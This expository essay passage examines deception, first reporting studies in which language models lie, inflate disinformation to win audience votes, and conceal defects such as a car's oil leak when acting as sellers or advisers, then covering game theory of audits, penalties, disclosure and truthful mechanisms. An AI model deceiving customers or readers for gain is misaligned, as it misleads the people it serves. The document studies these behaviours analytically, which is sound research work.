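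The results don't show that the models won because of their false claims. Llama's posts became more popular while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but barely more successful. The abstract obscures this by pairing figures from different models or training methods. For example, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

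People also preferred the trained version of Llama's sales pitches to the original's, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou didn't test whether false claims affected this preference, and nearly all of the pitches contained none.

The simulated buyers resemble credulous receivers. They saw the two pitches but not the product description, and they never found out whether a product matched its pitch. A rational buyer would learn to discount a seller's praise, as the mayor discounts the engineer's figure. Here only the sellers learned, so any exaggeration that pleased the buyers could persist.

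### A permitted move or a habit of lying?

A person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest elsewhere, and the same could be true of a model. Both players know that the rules allow bluffing, the prompt tells the model to win, and a model that refused to bluff would play badly. So the poker and Bluff results show how well models bluff when the rules allow it, but not whether they tend to lie to people who haven't agreed to play.

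Skill at betting games seems to carry over to other games. Shadarevian and colleagues built six new non-betting games, including a market and a negotiation, and the models' strength at betting predicted how well they did, even after accounting for their general ability. A model that plays hidden-information games well is therefore likely to do well in bargaining too, where misleading the other side can also help. But the comparison measured only winnings, not whether the stronger models were less honest.

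Merrill and Srivastava looked more directly for a link between lying in a game and deceiving people elsewhere. Besides playing Bluff, their models acted as a guide in a maze, an investment adviser, a used-car seller and a candidate negotiating a job offer. In each role, the model could gain by misleading someone. The car seller, for example, knew about an oil leak and could disclose or conceal it when the buyer asked.

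Merrill and Srivastava then searched for the attention heads that mattered most when a model committed to a lie in Bluff. Attention heads determine which earlier words a model draws on. The heads they found made up 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. When they replaced the activity of these heads with activity from an honest continuation, the words of the deceptive sentence became 46% to 75% less likely in new games of Bluff. Replacing the activity of the same heads reduced the probability by 31% to 77% in the other four roles. Replacing randomly chosen heads usually had an effect of less than 15%.

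They also tested the link in the other direction by training a classifier on patterns of attention in four of the five settings. It predicted commitments in the fifth better than chance, whichever setting was left out, including Bluff. A classifier that used only the words of the reasoning did barely better than chance. The models' lies therefore seem to share something that doesn't show in their vocabulary.

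Even if one sentence becomes less likely, the model might tell the same lie in other words. In a more practical test, Merrill and Srivastava adjusted the selected heads in R1-Distill Qwen-7B while it continued reasoning that was likely to end in deception. The share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They applied the adjustment only briefly, so a longer one might have reduced deception further.

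This is evidence of a shared mechanism, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The prompts told the investment adviser to maximise commissions and the car seller to close the sale. They also listed concealing a defect, or claiming a better job offer, among the actions the model could choose. A model could reasonably have treated all five settings as games in which deception was allowed. The labels are also imperfect, because any direction in the maze that isn't on a shortest path counts as deception, even if it was a mistake.

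El and Zou's experiment is stronger on this point because they told the models to be truthful, but it can't establish whether the models intended to deceive. GPT-4o judged only whether each message matched its source, so a model that inflated the number of deaths in a news story may have invented the figure without representing it as false. Training could also have made such inventions more common simply because the audience liked them, much as regret matching makes a profitable bluff more frequent. Readers would be misled either way, but by Sobel's definition the model would be lying only if it knew the right number.

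None of these experiments trained a model to bluff well in a game and then measured whether it became less honest with customers or users, which would be the most direct test. El and Zou cite a related finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively in other settings. But those examples were already bad behaviour, whereas a bluff in poker breaks no rule, so a model might learn to bluff in games and stay honest elsewhere.

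## When honesty is the best strategy: verification, penalties and rules

Most of the lies and bluffs described so far were profitable because nobody could check them in time, or because the liar lost little when caught. Repeated dealings can discourage lying by putting the liar's future trade at risk. Audits, proof, fines and carefully chosen rules can discourage it even between strangers who will never meet again.

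### An audit game

Suppose a factory owner reports each month whether his emissions stayed within the legal limit, which they do half the time. A favourable report earns him 1. The inspector can audit a report, which costs her 1 and always reveals the truth. Catching a false report lets her prevent damage that would otherwise cost her 5. If caught lying, the owner keeps his 1 but pays a penalty of 4.

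He has no reason to report a good month as a bad one, so she audits only favourable reports. If she audits a fraction *a* of them, a lie earns him 1 − 4*a* on average and admitting a bad month earns him 0, so he is indifferent between the two when *a* = 1/4.

Let β be the share of favourable reports that are false. An audit gains her 5β − 1 on average, so she is indifferent about auditing when β = 1/5. Of eight typical months, four are good and four are bad. If he lies in one of the bad months, he files five favourable reports, one of them false. In equilibrium, she audits a quarter of favourable reports and he lies in a quarter of bad months.

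This is much like poker with one hidden card. A false report is the bluff, and an audit is the call. But the audit game is not zero-sum, because the owner's lies hurt her without helping him. He averages 0.5 a month, the same as he would earn if he never lied.

### Why a larger penalty may not reduce lying

If the penalty doubles to 8, the owner is indifferent when 1 − 8a = 0, so the inspector audits only one favourable report in eight. The inspector's indifference condition, 5β − 1 = 0, doesn't contain the penalty, so the owner still lies in a quarter of bad months. If she kept auditing a quarter of the reports, he would stop lying, she would find nothing, and she would cut back until lying became worthwhile again.

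Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, proved the same result for a game between drivers and the police. A heavier fine for speeding leaves the rate of speeding unchanged and makes the police enforce the limit less often. Tsebelis thinks people expect otherwise because they treat the chance of being caught like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on what they do, even though the police respond to how many people speed. He calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

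Rewards for good behaviour fail in the same way. If the owner received 0.5 for admitting a bad month, the inspector would halve her audits and he would lie as often as before. To reduce lying, we have to change the inspector's payoffs. If an audit cost her only 0.5, audits would be worthwhile once one favourable report in ten was false, and the owner would lie in one bad month in nine. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) gives the general rule that when two sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

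Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that Tsebelis's result holds only in some cases. It fails, for example, when the penalty is smaller than the reward for lying, because the owner would then lie even if he expected an audit every time.

The result also depends on every audit costing the same. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and only the inspector knows it. With a penalty of 4, she still audits a quarter of favourable reports in equilibrium, those that cost less than 0.5 to check. At a cost of 0.5, she breaks even if one favourable report in ten is false, so the owner lies in 11% of bad months. With a penalty of 8, she audits only when the cost is below 0.25, and he lies in 5% of bad months. A larger penalty now reduces lying because the inspector needs fewer audits to deter the owner. She can choose the lowest-cost ones, which are worth doing even when lies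 are rare.

Laboratory evidence also falls between the two views. In the experiment in Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), some of the 196 participants could steal money from each other and others could pay to catch them. Harsher punishment led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced theft. People learned slowly, which may partly explain the drop in theft, since Tsebelis himself expects a heavier penalty to deter people until the police adjust.

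*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) offers another explanation. In its model, crime and inspection rates cycle around the equilibrium, and in a small population a chance fluctuation can eliminate crime altogether. Heavy penalties make this more likely and, surprisingly, so do light ones. Intermediate penalties carry the greatest risk of crime. But crime that dies out in this model can never return, so the model probably overstates how effective heavy penalties would be in a real city.

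### Committing to an audit rate

The inspector does better if she can commit to an audit rate before the owner reports. If she commits to auditing slightly more than a quarter of favourable reports, honesty is his best response. She then pays for an audit in about one month in eight and never misses a lie. The table compares her average monthly loss with and without this commitment.

| Penalty | Share of favourable reports audited | Her loss without commitment | Her loss with commitment |
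|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.063 |

A larger penalty helps the auditor only if she can commit in advance to how often she audits. She can then keep the other player honest with fewer audits. Without that commitment, he goes on lying at the same rate.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version of this result, which he traces to the mathematician Michael Maschler. An inspector who can commit chooses the same inspection rate as before, but the other side always obeys the rules instead of sometimes breaking them. The proof requires that the inspector prefer obedience at that rate. Suppose instead that lies did our inspector no harm and she earned a bonus of 5 for each one she caught. She would announce an audit rate just below a quarter, so that the owner would lie in every bad month and she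 would catch more lies.

An inspector who wants honesty may still find it hard to keep her commitment to audit. Once the owner is honest, every audit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so she is tempted to skip it. Von Stengel imagines her deciding whether to audit with a roulette wheel, or another random device whose odds the owner can verify. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe announcing such a commitment as a natural part of inspection.

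If an inspector has a limited number of visits, a country can wait until she has used them and then cheat. Suppose a country could divert nuclear material in either of two periods, and the inspector can visit only once. The country's payoff is 1 for a successful diversion, −1 for getting caught and 0 for obeying. If she visits in the first period with probability p, diverting at once has an average payoff of 1 − 2p. Waiting has an average payoff of p, because the country can safely divert in the second period only if she has already used her visit. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/3. If she commits to this probability, the country obeys in the first period, but one time in three it sees her use her visit then and diverts the material in the second.

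Commitment also has a drawback when an enforcer can repair damage as well as punish violations. In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, Leshem and Tabbach consider an enforcer who can either fix a policy in advance or wait and adjust it to the number of violations. Waiting gives up some deterrence, but it lets her direct her effort to where there is harm to repair.

### When silence is bad news

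In an audit, the receiver checks the claim, but sometimes the sender can prove it himself. Suppose a used car comes with a mechanic's certificate grading it from 1 to 5. Every grade is equally likely, and the car is worth $1,000 times its grade. The seller can show buyers the certificate or withhold it, but he can't forge it. Buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth.

If no seller showed a certificate, every car would sell for $3,000. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would therefore show theirs. The remaining cars would then be worth $2,000 on average, so sellers with a 3 would do the same. That would leave the 1s and 2s, worth $1,500 on average, so sellers with a 2 would show theirs as well. In the end, only the worst cars come without a certificate, and buyers know it. Economists call this result unravelling. Milgrom derived it in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman derived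 it the same year. The law doesn't have to require disclosure, because buyers assume the worst about anything a seller withholds.

Unravelling stops early if some sellers have no certificate and buyers can't tell which ones. The next table shows what happens as certificates become less common.

| Sellers who have a certificate | Grades they reveal | Price of a car without one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 to 5 | $1,000 |
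| 90% | 2 to 5 | $1,710 |
| 50% | 3 to 5 | $2,570 |

When half of the sellers have certificates, those whose certificate shows a 1 or a 2 hide it and pass as sellers who have none. By Sobel's definition, a seller with a 1 deceives the buyer by staying silent. Honest sellers without a certificate lose money as a result, because their cars are worth $3,000 on average but sell for $2,570.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that the theory overstates how much people disclose. Firms withhold information that investors would value, defendants often decline to speak, and some politicians don't release their tax returns. The article suggests that people may also stay silent because they don't know what their audience wants. Unravelling begins with the person who has the best news, so it requires some agreement about what good news is.

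### Lies that cost something

Many claims fall between cheap talk and proof. The sender can lie, but doing so takes effort, risks a fine or troubles his conscience. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a cost of lying to the model of the engineer who advises a mayor on a bridge.

Suppose the engineer wants an extra 250,000, so b = 1/4 and cheap talk conveys nothing. Now suppose he also loses k(x − θ)² when he reports x and the true figure is θ. If k = 1, lying by a given amount hurts him as much as the mayor choosing a figure that far from the one he prefers. Kartik's formulas then give the following equilibrium, in millions.

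| True figure | Engineer reports | Mayor spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.66 to 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

When the true figure is below 0.66, the mayor works it out exactly from the engineer's exaggerated report. The engineer gains nothing by exaggerating, but he would do worse if he stopped. If he honestly reported 0.40, she would assume the true figure was 0.20 and spend half of what the bridge needed.

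Each engineer has to claim more than those with lower figures, but nobody can claim more than 1, so those with the highest figures all make the same report and the mayor cannot tell them apart. Kartik shows that this happens at any finite cost of lying. As k grows, reports approach the truth and the group making the top report shrinks. As k falls towards zero, everyone claims the maximum and the mayor learns nothing.

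The cost of lying helps both the mayor and the engineer. The mayor's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.003, about what it would be with cheap talk if the engineer wanted only an extra 10,000. The engineer's average loss falls from 0.146 to 0.108, even though it now includes the cost of his lies. If he could not lie at all, his loss would be lower still, at 0.063.

*A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) applies a similar model to attacks such as false satellite signals that mislead a drone about its position. Where every position produces a different report, the drone can work out the truth, so the paper calls that range undeceivable. Where many positions produce the same report, the drone can investigate and obtain imperfect evidence about which part of the range it is in. Investigation is most useful there because the report alone can't distinguish between those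 positions.

### Rules that reward the truth

The mayor could remove the engineer's reason to lie instead of punishing lies. If he wants an extra 50,000, she could promise to add 50,000 to whatever figure he reports. He would then get what he wants by telling the truth. Her average loss would be 0.0025, compared with 0.0159 in the best equilibrium with cheap talk. Kartik describes a result by the economist Wouter Dessein that, in this model, whenever cheap talk could give the mayor any information, she does better to let the engineer decide than to listen to him. This need not hold when lying carries a penalty. With b = 1/4 and k = 1, her loss from letting the engineer decide would be 0.063, about twenty times her loss from listening to his inflated reports.

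The revelation principle is a general theorem about such rules. For any equilibrium of any game in which players have private information, a designer can create another game in which the players report their information to her, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the results are the same.

An auction shows why. Suppose that two people want a painting, and each values it at some amount between $0 and $100, all equally likely and known only to that person. They submit sealed bids, and the winner pays what he bid. In equilibrium, each bids half of his value, so someone who values the painting at $80 bids $40. Now suppose that the auctioneer asks for their values instead and promises to enter half of each as a bid. The same person should now report $80, because the auctioneer will then enter his best bid, $40. If he reported $60, she would enter only $30. In the same way, the designer in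 the theorem does the misrepresenting that the players would otherwise do themselves.

In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding honestly is the best strategy whatever the other bidders do. Suppose a bidder values a painting at $80. He gains nothing by bidding $60. If the highest rival bid is below $60, he wins and pays the same price as if he had bid $80, and if it is $70, he loses the auction and misses a $10 profit. Bidding $100 doesn't help either, because it changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then he pays more than the painting is worth to him.

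Honest bids cost the seller nothing in this example. Under either set of rules, the bidder who values the item at $80 wins 80% of the time and pays an average of $40 when he wins.

Both the theorem and the auction depend on the designer keeping to the rules. Suppose the bids are $80 and $50. A seller who sees them could invent a third bid of $79 and collect $79 instead of $50. Bidders who expected this would bid less than their true values again. Similarly, once the engineer has honestly reported 0.40, the mayor would rather spend 0.40 than the 0.45 she promised. If he expects her to do that, he will exaggerate.

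The bidders must also act separately. If the one who values the painting at $50 agrees to bid nothing, the other gets it free and they can share the $50 he saves. The second-price rule encourages bidders to be honest with the seller, but it also makes this agreement against her easy to keep, because the accomplice could win only by bidding more than $80 for something he values at $50. In an auction where the winner pays his own bid, he has to bid very little to profit from the agreement, so the accomplice can betray him by bidding a dollar more.

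### Why not make poker and Diplomacy honest?

We can apply the revelation principle to the poker game with one hidden card. The bettor would tell a machine which card he held, and the machine would bet every winning card and half of the losing ones for him. He would have no reason to lie to the machine, but it would mislead his opponent as often as he did when he played for himself. If the machine also showed her the card, they would in effect be playing with it face up.

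A fine for bluffing has the same problem as a penalty in the audit game. Suppose a player caught bluffing pays 4 chips to the house. If his opponent calls with probability c, a bluff earns him 2(1 − c) − 6c on average, which is zero when she calls a quarter of the time instead of half. Her payoffs haven't changed, so he still bluffs with half of his losing cards. If she received the fine, she would have more reason to call, and he would bluff with only a quarter of them. To stop bluffing entirely, the house would have to look at his cards and forbid the bet, which would also reveal his cards.

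In Diplomacy, everyone sees the orders at the end of each turn, so checking whether a player kept a promise takes no extra effort. But only the other players can punish a broken promise, and they weaken their own positions by doing so. The rules could impose a penalty instead, such as the loss of a supply centre for each broken promise. Players would then presumably make fewer promises, or word them so vaguely that nobody could prove a breach.

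A designer who wanted honest players would also have to stop them from making secret agreements with each other, as a seller must stop bidders from colluding, but such agreements are most of the game in Diplomacy. Honest reports would not be enough either, because a Diplomacy player can change his plans after reporting them, while a poker player cannot change his cards. The designer would have to hold him to the orders he reported. Binding contracts like those used by Kramár and colleagues' programs would do this, but then players would no longer have to judge whether to trust their allies to keep an agreement.
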